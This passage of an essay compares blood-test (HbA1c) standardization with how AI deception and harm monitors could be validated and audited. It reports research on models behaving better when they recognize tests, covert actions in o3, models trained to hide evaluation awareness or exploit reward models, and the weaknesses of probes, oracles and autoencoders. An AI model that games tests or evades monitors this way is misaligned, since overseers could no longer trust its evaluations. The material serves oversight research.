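The equation converts the threshold for diagnosing diabetes, 48 mmol/mol, to 4.39 + 2.15 = 6.54, or 6.5% in the older unit. It has stayed stable since 2004, so doctors can still use the trial's findings. It works only because the old method's error was nearly constant. No equation could have corrected an error that varied unpredictably from patient to patient, and nobody knows whether the difference between two vendors' deception monitors is nearly constant or unpredictable.

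The choice of scale also affects how large a disagreement looks. Weykamp's goal for variation between laboratories is under 3.5% in NGSP units but under 5% in IFCC units, because dropping the constant 2.15 makes the average smaller relative to the spread. The zero of a probe's score is even more arbitrary, since a developer can move it anywhere by changing the offset b.

### Certification, surveys and the fall in disagreement

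To certify a method, a manufacturer measures 40 patient samples and compares the results with those of a secondary reference laboratory. At least 36 must agree within 5%. Until NGSP tightened the rule in 2019, 37 had to agree within 6%. The certificate lasts one year and, as NGSP's *Obtaining Certification* specifies, covers only the reagents and instruments used in the comparison. More than 400 methods had a certificate by 2025.

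The College of American Pathologists runs a separate survey of ordinary laboratories, sending them blood samples and grading their results. Until 2007 it compared each laboratory only with others that used the same method, so a whole group could share an error and still pass. It then began grading against NGSP's reference values. At first it allowed results to differ from those values by up to 15%, a limit that 99% of laboratories met, and it then lowered the limit in steps.

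| Year | Permitted error | Coefficient of variation across all laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1993 | None set | Over 20% |
| 2010 | 8% | 3.5% to 4.2% |
| 2014 | 6% | 3.4% to 3.8% |
| 2020 | 6% | 2.6% to 3.1% |
| 2026 | 6% | 2.5% to 3.0% |

The figures from 2010 onwards come from *College of American Pathologists (CAP) GH5 Survey Data* (Rohlfing, 2026), and the latest survey covers about 2,500 laboratories. Most of this happened without government limits, since US federal rules set no error limit for HbA1c until January 2025. That limit, 8%, is looser than the college's own because regulators feared that a stricter one would reduce access to testing.

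English and Lenters-Westra call the result a great success, which seems fair, but some disagreement remains. In the second survey of 2026, laboratories measured a sample with a reference value of 8.01%. Those using one Tosoh analyser reported 8.35% on average, while those using one Siemens analyser reported 7.56%, below the 8% line. Portable devices do worse. In a recent evaluation, only 5 of 19 met both the IFCC's and NGSP's criteria against at least one reference laboratory. Coverage is also incomplete. Chakraborty (2026) acknowledges in *A call for national standardization and cut-off validation* that not all laboratories in India use traceable methods.

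### The organizations behind a shared test

A scheme like this needs organizations that measure, supply reference materials and check the measurers. Each job has its own international standard, and accreditation bodies, usually national ones, inspect organizations against it.

ISO/IEC 17025 requires testing and calibration laboratories to validate their methods, evaluate the uncertainty of their results, keep their calibrations traceable and, where possible, compare their results with other laboratories'. Medical laboratories generally use a related standard, ISO 15189. Weykamp says an HbA1c laboratory should also measure two control samples, one low and one high, in every run.

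ISO 17034 requires producers of reference materials to show that each material is uniform and stable. If they certify a value, they must also state its uncertainty and trace the value to a reference. The European Reference Laboratory for Glycohemoglobin does this kind of work for HbA1c. Each year it makes eight pools of blood from at least ten donors, the IFCC network assigns values to the pools, and manufacturers use the pools to calibrate their own products.

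ISO/IEC 17043 covers proficiency-test providers such as the College of American Pathologists. These providers send participants samples without revealing the values, score the answers and guard against collusion.

These standards also apply outside chemistry. Laboratories that test the security of computer products already hold ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation, so a regulator would only have to write the technical content of the test, not new rules for the organizations. For activation monitors, the measuring laboratory could be an auditor or a vendor's own monitoring team. Another body should supply the labelled conversations so that vendors can't choose easy ones.

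### The traceability chain for a monitor

Each HbA1c result on a patient's chart links back, step by step, to a defined molecule. The table compares that chain with the one a deception monitor would need.

| Link | HbA1c | Deception monitor | Does the monitor's link exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Defined quantity | Haemoglobin with glucose on the first amino acid of its β chain | A definition precise enough for different people to label a conversation the same way | No agreed definition |
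| 2. Primary reference | Pure substances in known proportions | Conversations with a label known from how they arose | In part |
| 3. Reference procedure | Cutting off and measuring fragments | A slow, careful labelling method with known uncertainty | No |
| 4. Reference laboratories | 15 approved laboratories | Independent groups that label the same conversations and compare results | No |
| 5. Working reference material | Pools of patients' blood with assigned values | Conversations with assigned labels and stated uncertainties | Labelled sets exist, but without links 3 and 4 behind them |
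| 6. Maker's calibration | The manufacturer assigns values to its own calibrators | The vendor sets its monitor's threshold | Yes, but each vendor does it differently |
| 7. Routine result | A patient's HbA1c | The live alarm rate | Yes, but it traces back no further than link 6 |

With funding and coordination, several institutes could supply links 3 and 4 by labeling the same few thousand conversations, publishing how often they disagree and settling on a procedure. The first link is harder because deception can't be defined by a molecule, as glycated hemoglobin can. *AgentDecept*'s three types of deception are one candidate for a definition, and a regulator might have to choose one for practical reasons, much as NGSP chose its first reference method.

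The second link partly exists in model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a known hidden behaviour, but HbA1c testing gives a reason for caution. The pure substances used as the primary reference for HbA1c do not work in routine instruments, so manufacturers receive pooled blood instead. Even pooled blood caused errors when frozen. In a 2014 evaluation, 3 of 7 portable instruments had been calibrated with frozen material and read too low on fresh blood. Deception trained into a model on purpose could differ from ordinary deception in the same way.

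Activation monitors are also harder to compare than blood tests, because a laboratory can test the same blood sample on ten instruments, but an act of deception takes place in only one model. If both vendors run the same deceptive transcript through their models, each model is only processing a record of deception, and its activations may differ from those it computes when it deceives someone itself. If each model instead writes its own replies, the two monitors are tested on different cases, and one model may produce very few deceptive replies. A shared test has to accept one of these weaknesses or combine the two designs.

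Updates would also make the chain harder to maintain. English and Lenters-Westra note that some makers of portable HbA1c devices produce new batches so often that they can't repeat the full calibration each time. An AI vendor may change its model, its probe or its threshold between annual tests. By analogy with NGSP's certificates, approval would cover one combination of the three and lapse when any of them changed.

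### The eleven-gate contract

A chain of references ensures that laboratories agree on the answers, but somebody still has to decide what a monitor must be shown to do. *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), from Fujitsu, proposes the most developed candidate, a "validation contract" of eleven checks called gates, and applies it to probes for harmful requests and related behaviour. Eight gates concern prediction, two concern causes, and one reports the result of a stress test without setting a pass mark.

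| Gate | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Training examples represent the property, without placeholders or heavy repetition | Partial: 4 of 22 checks failed |
| Layer | The chosen layer lies 25% to 80% of the way through the model, and nearby layers are reported | Pass |
| Shortcut | Rewording the texts lowers AUROC by less than 0.15 | Pass: it fell by 0.007 |
| Transfer | AUROC is at least 0.75 on kinds of harm absent from training | Pass |
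| Length control | AUROC changes by no more than 0.05 when texts of both classes have similar lengths | Partial |
| Natural distribution | AUROC is at least 0.70 on real conversations | Partial: passed on 4 datasets, with 4 more untested |
| Input only | The probe's AUROC is at least 0.10 above that of a classifier that sees the words before any layer has processed them | Pass |
| Permutation null | After retraining on shuffled labels, AUROC is within 0.05 of 0.5 | Pass |
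| Obfuscation | Reports the fall in AUROC under deliberate interference | No pass mark |
| Triangulation | Three methods of estimating the probe direction's causal effect agree | Fail |
| Specificity | Removing the direction leaves the model's other abilities intact | Partial: one family passed, one failed, two untested |

Li and colleagues tested open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters from four families, Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. They used five scenarios: requests framed as evaluations, jailbreak templates (prompts designed to get around refusals), changes of persona, sycophancy, and requests that mix languages. Including repeated runs and two base models, they compared a probe with another detector 60 times. The probe won 25 comparisons, tied 13 and lost 22. Five of the eight predictive gates passed and three partly passed.

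The gates can catch failures that a good AUROC would hide. In the persona scenario on Llama, reply length alone had an AUROC of 0.995, compared with 0.728 for the probe. A vendor could have scored very well with a monitor that did little more than count words. The data gate exists because a bug in Li and colleagues' software once filled the training examples with placeholder strings, and the probe scored perfectly by recognizing them.

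The numerical limits are less well founded. Li and colleagues describe them as operational choices, and a gate that lets AUROC fall by 0.15 after rewording is lenient. A regulator would need live monitors to meet a minimum recall at a fixed false-alarm rate, and none of the gates requires this. The contract's code and data are also public, which helps researchers but would let vendors tune their monitors to the test.

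### How the comparator changed the result

A vendor will want to show that its monitor adds something to cheaper methods, but Li and colleagues found that their probe's advantage depended heavily on which cheaper method they compared it with. They measured the advantage as the probe's AUROC minus the other detector's. In the scenario where requests were framed as evaluations, the probe led by about 0.40 over a detector that searched replies for 16 patterns typical of refusals. That detector's AUROC was between 0.31 and 0.49, which is worse than guessing, so it was easy to beat.

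They then compared probes with safety judges, which are separate models that rate a text as safe or unsafe. They also distinguished the input task, telling whether a request is harmful, from the behaviour task, telling whether the model's reply is unsafe.

| Comparator | Task | Probe's lead in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score from three judges | Input | +0.08 |
| Highest score from three judges | Behaviour | −0.01 |
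| Best single judge, ShieldGemma-9B | Input | +0.018 |
| Best single judge, Granite-Guardian | Behaviour | −0.010 |

The probes' lead nearly vanished on inputs and turned slightly negative on behaviour when they were compared with the best judges. These two results are exploratory, because Li and colleagues chose the best probe and the best judge after seeing the results. The +0.40 also came from a different mixture of probes than the results in the table, so the weak comparator may not explain the whole drop. Even so, a test that let vendors choose their own comparators would invite inflated claims.

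Two harm probes can score the same exchange very differently if they were trained for different tasks. When someone asked Llama for a graphic description of domestic violence, it refused. A probe trained to recognize harmful requests scored this exchange 0.998, and one trained to predict unsafe replies scored it 0.069. Both scores were correct, because the request was harmful and the reply was safe. Two vendors could each use one of these probes, honestly call it a harm monitor, and report very different alarm rates for identical models.

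In a later experiment with stricter separation of training and test requests, Li and colleagues trained probes directly on behaviour. These probes read only the prompt and had AUROCs of 0.983 on Llama, 0.938 on Gemma, 0.899 on Mistral and 0.889 on Qwen. The Llama probe reached 0.973 among harmful requests alone, so it was doing more than recognizing harmful subjects. This suggests that a vendor's probe can pass a behavioural test if the vendor trains it for that purpose. But the labels came from safety judges, and errors that the judges share would not show up in these scores.

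The sycophancy scenario shows that labels can become the main problem. Li and colleagues measured agreement between three judges with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Two general-purpose models agreed at 0.80, but Llama-Guard, a specialized safety classifier, agreed with them at only 0.24 and 0.28. The average of 0.44 is below the contract's 0.6 threshold for flagging a problem. Probes lost all 12 sycophancy comparisons, and it is hard to tell whether the probes or the labels were at fault. Human labels could have helped, but Li and colleagues could not recover the completed label sheets from an earlier check and withdrew its results.

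A scoring mistake can be larger than the real effect. In one comparison on Qwen, the researchers read a judge's scores in reverse, which gave the probe a lead of +0.818. The corrected lead was +0.030. A second laboratory running the same test would probably have caught the mistake at once, so comparisons between laboratories are useful even before anyone agrees on a reference.

### Calls for a metrology of AI

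Support for this kind of work extends beyond probe researchers. The fullest statement is *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a set of research priorities that grew out of an April 2025 conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. They included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, staff of several governments' AI safety institutes, and a researcher from LNE, France's national metrology laboratory, all taking part as individuals.

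The document calls for better metrology, so that measurements of AI risk are "precise and repeatable". Song and colleagues argue that lower uncertainty would reduce the need for large safety margins, which gives vendors a reason to cooperate. They also want protocols that different organizations can share, and secure test materials that developers can't game. To show the need, they point out that evaluations of AI systems' values can give very different results after simple changes in experimental design.

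Precision and repeatability would not be enough, since the diabetes trial's method was repeatable for decades while it read 2 points too high. Bilson and colleagues' work on the uncertainty of classifiers addresses another part of the problem, but neither effort supplies the missing definition of deception or a reference procedure for labelling it.

### Why a pass would not make alarm rates comparable

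Critics can still object that the regulator wanted to compare two live alarm rates, which a pass on a shared test doesn't allow. Suppose the test requires a recall of at least 80% and a false-alarm rate of at most 0.1%. Two vendors each handle a million conversations, of which 1,000 are deceptive. The first vendor's monitor barely passes, raising 800 true alarms and 999 false ones. The second has a recall of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 0.001%, so it raises 990 true alarms and about 10 false ones. The alarm rates are 0.18% and 0.10%, so the first model looks almost twice as deceptive, even though both monitors passed and both models deceive equally often.

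HbA1c certification largely avoids this because its limits apply to the reading. If two instruments' readings are each within 5% of the reference value, they differ by at most about 10%. A monitor's limits apply to its errors on individual conversations, and when harmless conversations outnumber deceptive ones 999 to 1, even a small permitted false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than true ones.

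The regulator could reduce the problem by requiring vendors to publish their monitors' recall and false-alarm rates on the test, with uncertainties, as well as the verdict. The IFCC's certificates already show a method's bias and imprecision alongside its grade of gold, silver, bronze or standard. With the vendors' figures, the regulator could correct each vendor's alarm rate for its monitor's errors before comparing them, provided that the monitors made errors as often on real traffic as in the test.

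Experience with blood tests suggests that this condition often fails. Rohlfing warns that NGSP certifies a method under optimal conditions, at the manufacturer's site, with one instrument and one batch of reagents. Rohlfing advises laboratories to look at survey results as well as certification. AI traffic probably varies more than blood does. One vendor may serve mostly programmers while another runs a companion app, and the same monitor could have different error rates on the two vendors' traffic.

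The closest equivalent to the blood surveys would be to send labelled conversations through every vendor's live service several times a year, without telling the vendor which conversations are tests. The surveys work because the college can mail samples containing a known amount of HbA1c. A regulator can send a chosen prompt, but it can't know whether the model deceived anyone until it sees the reply.

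## The case for auditors building a monitor for each model

A common test is informative only if models behave in it as they do in ordinary use. Many models can now tell when they are being tested, and some behave better when they notice. Supporters of a third approach therefore want outside auditors to examine each model's internals themselves, using whatever tools suit that model. The drawback is that every model gets a different instrument, but supporters care more about the auditor's independence from the vendor.

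### From black-box audits to access parity

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sets out the general argument. At the time, outside auditors of leading commercial models could usually only send prompts and read the replies, which is known as black-box access. Such auditors can try only a tiny fraction of possible prompts, so they can miss rare failures. They also can't study the model separately from the filters around it. And a developer who knows what a test contains can change the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying fault.

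White-box access lets auditors search for failures more efficiently and look for the mechanism behind a behaviour. It also lets them fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples), which can reveal a dangerous ability that does not appear in ordinary tests. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

Apollo Research and AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies, made more specific demands in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026). They want outside evaluators to receive activations, fine-tuning access, versions of the model with weaker safeguards, and the raw chain of thought, which is the unedited text a model writes while working out its reply. Some vendors use steering, which adds or subtracts a direction in a model's activations while it runs. If a vendor steers its model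 during safety tests to make it treat them more like real use, Apollo and AVERI want outside evaluators to be able to do the same.

The last demand is an instance of access parity, a rule that gives outside evaluators access equivalent to whatever the vendor's own evaluators used, unless the vendor can show that outsiders don't need it or that an alternative works as well. Parity is a sensible check on vendors that keep their best methods to themselves, but it makes the auditor's access depend on the vendor's own practices. A vendor whose staff never steer the model wouldn't have to let outsiders steer it, so two vendors could follow the same rule and allow quite different audits. Apollo Research evaluates models for AI companies before release, so it would benefit from the access it requests. Its case rests mainly on the evidence about models that recognize tests.

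### How evaluation awareness distorts tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish tests from ordinary use and adjust its behaviour accordingly. It can distort comparisons between vendors as well as individual scores. Suppose two models each deceive users in 5% of ordinary conversations but in only 1% of conversations they recognize as tests. If the first model recognizes 80% of an auditor's test conversations, it will deceive in 1.8% of them (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5%). If the second recognizes only 10%, it will deceive in 4.6%. The first model will appear to deceive less than half as often as the second, even though both deceive real users at the same rate.

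Auditors can catch some evaluation awareness by reading the chain of thought, since models sometimes write that they seem to be in a test, which researchers call verbalized awareness. But a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison of two Anthropic models by the UK AI Security Institute. When the institute asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But the rate of unprompted mentions of being evaluated fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. An auditor who counted only those mentions would have concluded that awareness had fallen.

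The clearest evidence that awareness of being evaluated affects behaviour comes from a project by Apollo Research and OpenAI on o3, a reasoning model from 2025. Researchers edited o3's chain of thought and found that removing reasoning about being evaluated raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, while inserting such reasoning lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. The starting rates probably differ because researchers can remove this reasoning only from cases that already contain it.

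Other experiments showed weaker effects. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) found that similar edits changed the answers of open-weight reasoning models only slightly, if at all. Anthropic steered an early version of Claude Mythos Preview away from directions associated with being tested. According to the model's system card, its published report on safety testing, the model cooperated more with attempts at misuse, but its propensity for deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. How much a model's awareness of being tested improves its scores therefore varies with the model and the behaviour, and an auditor who can't edit the reasoning or steer the model has no good way to estimate the effect.

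### Activation oracles

A probe detects only the property for which somebody labelled examples. An activation oracle can answer any question about an activation in words, though not always correctly. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built theirs from copies of the models they wanted to study, and an auditor uses one as follows:

1. Run the model under study on a text and record activations at one layer.
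2. Write a prompt for the oracle that contains one placeholder token for each activation, followed by a question such as "What is the secret word?"
3. Add each recorded activation to the oracle's own activation at the matching placeholder, near the start of the oracle's stack of layers.
4. Let the oracle write its answer.

The third step uses the formula

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

where h is the oracle's own activation and v is the recorded one. If h is (3, 4), its length is 5. If v is (0, 20), dividing it by its length gives (0, 1), so h′ = (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9). The rescaling keeps the direction of v and discards its length, which lets one oracle accept activations of very different sizes.

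Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle on about a million examples of three kinds. In some, the oracle answered questions about an instruction the model had received, such as to talk like a pirate, using only activations from the conversation. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was positive. In the rest, it predicted up to 20 tokens that came before or after the recorded activations.

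They then tested the oracles on models that had acquired hidden knowledge or behavior through separate training. In a task called Taboo, each of 20 models gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another task, a model followed coded instructions that it had learned not to reveal. The oracle's accuracy was 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier method that used internals, but Anthropic acknowledges in its summary of the work that simple prompting tricks did better than the oracle. In a third task, the oracle helped an auditing agent identify the subject of a model's harmful training, such as risky financial advice, about as well as an earlier method did. Overall, oracles matched or beat the best earlier method of any kind on three of four tasks.

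### Natural language autoencoders

Oracles depend on auditors asking the right question, but a natural language autoencoder describes an activation without being given a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built one from two additional copies of the model under study (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). The verbalizer turns an activation into a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor produces an estimate of the activation from those paragraphs alone.

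Training rewards descriptions from which the reconstructor can recover the activation accurately. If z is the description of activation h, and R(z) is the reconstruction, the error is the average of

‖h − R(z)‖²

over many activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the share of variation explained, which is 1 − L/V. Here L is the average error and V is the error from guessing the average activation every time. If V is 10 and L is 3, the autoencoder explains 70% of the variation. Theirs reached 60% to 80%.

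This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. To give training a good start, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a model would be "thinking" at the end of each one. They trained both copies on these guesses before rewarding reconstruction.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an auditing test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. This training gave the model dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes. An AI agent acted as the auditor and succeeded if it found the motive behind the habits. Agents with a natural language autoencoder succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the model's training data, while agents with other tools succeeded less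 than 3% of the time.

An audit's outcome can depend on which layer the auditor reads. Autoencoders trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint produced descriptions that mentioned reward models, but those trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through did not. Agents that could search the model's pretraining text did well without an autoencoder, and adding one did not help. This supports Casper and colleagues' call for access to training data as well as internals.

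### Unverbalized awareness in Claude models

Anthropic has used these autoencoders to look for evaluation awareness that a model does not put into words. It ran automated audits in which another AI model confronted Claude Mythos Preview with difficult scenarios, discarded transcripts in which the scenario itself mentioned testing, and read the activation just before each of Mythos's turns. According to Anthropic's system card, 83.0% of turns showed no awareness and 9.4% were ambiguous. Only the activations suggested awareness in 6.5% of turns, only the text did in 0.8%, and both did in 0.3%. As a control, Anthropic read about 2,700 turns from its employees' use of Claude for coding and found signs of awareness in seven, or about 0.3%.

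Another widely quoted figure, 16%, comes from a different experiment, which used a test of whether Claude Opus 4.6 takes destructive actions, such as deleting important files, while writing code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and generated a description of the activation at each one. They counted a transcript as showing awareness of being tested if a separate AI grader found signs of it in any of the 50 descriptions. By this rule, 16% of transcripts showed awareness, although the model never mentioned being tested. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and under 1% on ordinary conversations from users who had agreed to share their data.

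The contrast with ordinary use suggests that the tool detects something real. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that making test prompts more realistic tended to lower the measured rate, and that steering the model towards or away from evaluation awareness changed the rate as expected. But they warn that their measurements are not calibrated, so they can't be taken as the model's true rate of awareness.

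The number of tokens sampled also affects the result. If every token had the same independent chance of a positive reading, a rate of 16% over 50 tokens would become about 3% over 10 tokens and 29% over 100. Real tokens are not independent, but auditors who chose different sample sizes could still report very different rates for the same transcripts.

### Plausible descriptions that are wrong

Fluent answers can make both tools seem more reliable than they are. Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles often guess wrong and rarely express uncertainty, because they weren't trained to. Anthropic describes a subtler problem. A model's activations might encode several facts about a user but not the conclusion that the user is Irish. An oracle could infer that conclusion from the facts and report it as the model's. In a test for deception, an auditor could similarly attribute an intention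 to the model that the oracle had inferred.

An oracle can also answer by reconstructing the nearby text from the activation and inferring the answer from that text, as *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains. It would then tell the auditor little that isn't in the transcript. Another risk is that an oracle misses particular concepts, as *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes in fine-tuned oracles.

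Natural language autoencoders also produce false claims. One description of the activations for a poem about a rabbit included the quote "Wearing my white jacket", which was nowhere in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more often right than specific details, and that claims repeated across several tokens were more reliable. They could check these claims against the text, but auditors can't use the text to check a claim that the model suspects it is being tested.

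Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee true descriptions. In an experiment on a small Qwen model, *How robust are natural language autoencoders* started an autoencoder on entirely implausible statements instead of Claude's guesses. After training, it reconstructed activations nearly as well as normal autoencoders, but 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Two auditors could therefore build autoencoders with similar reconstruction scores and get unrelated descriptions of the same activation.

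The tools also miss awareness that is plain from the text. In the Mythos audits, the model openly showed awareness in 1.1% of turns, and the autoencoder flagged only about 27% of those (0.3% of all turns). It may have missed some because the awareness arose later in the turn, after the single activation that Anthropic read.

To test such tools against a known answer, Donnelly and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to print a section sign (§) in its reply when it recognized an evaluation, and to avoid mentioning the evaluation in its reasoning. They then used probes, oracles and the Jacobian lens to try to predict the sign from activations recorded before the model printed it. The Jacobian lens translates an activation into words that the activation makes the model likely to produce. The table gives the AUROC for the best version of each tool, using activations from just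 before the model began to reason.

| Dataset | Probe | Jacobian lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real user conversations) | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench (evaluation awareness) | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers (evaluation awareness) | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

No tool was reliable, and all three were close to chance on Triggers. The results also overstate how well the tools work, because Donnelly and colleagues picked the best versions after seeing the scores. The BBH scores are even weaker evidence, because the opening word of a prompt predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. However, the team built the tools on the original Qwen model so that the tools couldn't learn what the sign meant, and an auditor who built tools on the target model might do better. The team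 did not test natural language autoencoders. The sign also tracked exam-style questions much better than safety tests, so the experiment provides little evidence about the recognition that worries Apollo Research most.

### Comparing separately built tools

Two tools that measure the same property can give different results even on the same model. Anthropic built both an autoencoder and a difference-of-means probe for evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos Preview. The probe was noisy, and its scores correlated only weakly with the autoencoder's results. If one auditor had used the probe and another the autoencoder, their findings would have differed for reasons unrelated to the model. In a comparison across vendors, the models, test scenarios and graders would also differ.

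The unit counted can affect the result more than the choice of tool. Using its autoencoder, Anthropic found unverbalized awareness of being tested in under 7% of Mythos's turns, but in 28.7% of separate conversations and a majority of full investigations, each of which can contain many conversations. A regulator couldn't determine which model recognizes tests more often by comparing any of these figures with the 16% for Opus 4.6.

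Results also depend on the auditor's skill. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions by hand for each secret-keeping task and kept the one that worked better on a separate set of prompts. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simply rewording a question shifted scores by about 10 points in either direction. An experienced auditor will choose better questions, layers and tokens than a novice, so a model may look safer because its auditor was less capable.

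The compute needed for training varies a great deal between tools. Training an oracle took 10 hours on one high-end GPU for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 hours on a newer one for a 70-billion-parameter model, which is little compute for an audit. The main stage of training an autoencoder for a 27-billion-parameter model took a day and a half on 16 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours. Auditors may not have to start again after every update, since oracles trained on a model also worked on fine-tuned versions of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw good transfer for autoencoders too, though they didn't study it carefully.

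Running an autoencoder is a bigger obstacle because it generates about 500 tokens for each activation it describes. Describing every token of a 1,000-token reply would take about half a million tokens. These tools therefore suit audits of selected transcripts, and an auditor monitoring live traffic would have to use a probe instead.

### Comparable standards of evidence

Supporters can reply that a regulator needs comparable conclusions, which may require only comparable standards of evidence. Financial auditors check a bank's loans and a supermarket's stock in different ways, but investors can compare the resulting opinions because the auditors follow common standards. Casper and colleagues moved toward such standards when they argued that nobody can properly interpret an audit without knowing the auditor's access and methods.

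Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing*, with higher levels giving more confidence in an audit's findings. The lowest level resembles the outside evaluations that AI companies already use, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Two audits at the same level could use different tools and still support similar claims.

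This reply works better for claims about how thoroughly auditors looked for hidden deception, which they could state on a common scale, than for claims about how often a model deceives. The regulator with two reports of 0.1% wanted to know which model deceives more often, and auditors could not use that scale to say.

A standard for evidence would also have to cover how often an auditor's tools find a problem when there is one. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden motive, and an auditor finds nothing. If the auditor's methods would find such a motive 80% of the time and never raise a false alarm, the chance falls to 0.04/0.84, or about 5%. If they would find it only 15% of the time, the chance falls only to 0.17/0.97, or about 18%. In the Haiku auditing test, 15% was the highest rate achieved by agents with an autoencoder but no training data.

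With the fine-tuning access that Apollo Research requests, auditors could estimate this detection rate for each vendor. They would train hidden behaviours into copies of the vendor's model, ask colleagues who haven't been told what they are to look for them, and publish how many were found. The estimate would be too high if deliberately trained behaviours are easier to find than those that arise by accident. Karvonen and colleagues caution similarly about their own tests, since ordinary training changes a model in many more ways than the narrow training they used.

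## The case for relying on outputs instead of internal states

Sceptics can argue that text already gives the regulator a common format for every vendor's model. Activations differ between models in width, depth and coordinates, but all the models write replies, and many also write tool calls (commands to other software) and a chain of thought. One text monitor can read all of this, so nobody has to map coordinates, disclose an architecture or build a new monitor for each vendor.

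Using text also removes one obstacle to a shared test, because ten laboratories can score the same transcript even if the deception occurred in only one model. The regulator could write its definition of deception into a judge model's instructions and run that judge on every vendor's transcripts.

These conveniences would matter less if activations revealed much more than text. For harmful requests, at least, they may not.

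### Monitors and refusals at the same false-alarm rate

*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, October 2026) compared activation monitors with a simple output, the model's refusal. Refusing a harmful request counts as a hit, and refusing a harmless one counts as a false alarm.

They tested 38 monitors on 15 open models from Meta, Alibaba, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, with up to 32 billion parameters. The monitors differed in their classifier, their training examples and the token they read. Some were versions of Latent Guard, which its developers designed to catch harmful requests even when the model complies. Latent Guard measures how much closer a prompt's activations are to the average for harmful prompts than to the average for harmless ones.

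Every activation monitor had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on ordinary prompts, so Mishra and colleagues used harder prompts. These included 1,712 harmful requests disguised by slang, misspellings, persuasive justifications or jailbreak templates, and 536 harmless requests that looked suspicious, such as one for a plan to "assassinate procrastination".

They set each monitor's threshold to flag as many harmless prompts as the model refused. The median model refused 4.5% of the harmless prompts (about 24) and 32.1% of the harmful ones.

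Unless monitors are compared at the same false-alarm rate, one can look better just by flagging more prompts. One probe had its threshold set on ordinary harmless prompts. Of the harmful prompts that models had answered, it flagged 72% of the persuasively framed requests and 79% of the jailbreaks. But it also flagged 35% of the harmless prompts in the harder set, about eight times as many as the models refused.

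The table gives medians over the 15 models at the matched rate. The probes and the first two text classifiers were trained on the same 4,000 labelled examples.

| Detector | Reads | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | – | 32.1% |
| Latent Guard, end of the request | Activations | 22.5% |
| Linear probe, end of the request | Activations | 31.5% |
| Small neural network, end of the request | Activations | 36.0% |
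| Classifier using word frequencies | Text | 23.9% |
| Small neural network using sentence embeddings | Text | 34.9% |
| Llama Guard 3, a ready-made safety classifier | Text | 39.5% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | Activations | 43.9% |

At the end of the request, the best activation monitor performed about as well as the model's refusal, clearly better in two models and clearly worse in two. Just before the reply, Latent Guard was clearly better than the refusal in 12 models and worse in none, but by then it was largely detecting the model's decision to refuse.

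Mishra and colleagues showed this with prompts that one model refused and another answered. Let π(A) be the AUROC with which model A's monitor picks out the prompts A refused, and π(B) the same for model B. Their statistic is

Π = π(A) + π(B) − 1

If both monitors depended only on the text and gave the same scores, an AUROC of 0.7 for A would mean 0.3 for B, and Π would be 0, because A refused exactly the prompts that B answered. A positive Π means that each monitor follows its own model. Latent Guard had a Π of 0.05 at the end of the request and 0.42 just before the reply. The model's own probability of starting its reply with a refusal had a Π of 0.49. All the monitors that consistently beat the refusal had a Π of at least 0.25.

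A monitor that follows the refusal can't serve as an independent check on it. Part of its gain was also an artefact, because the researchers detected refusals by searching for stock phrases. Of 135 replies to harmful prompts that the search had counted as answers, another model labelled only 13 as giving harmful help. Most of the others were partial answers, sanitized answers or refusals that used different wording.

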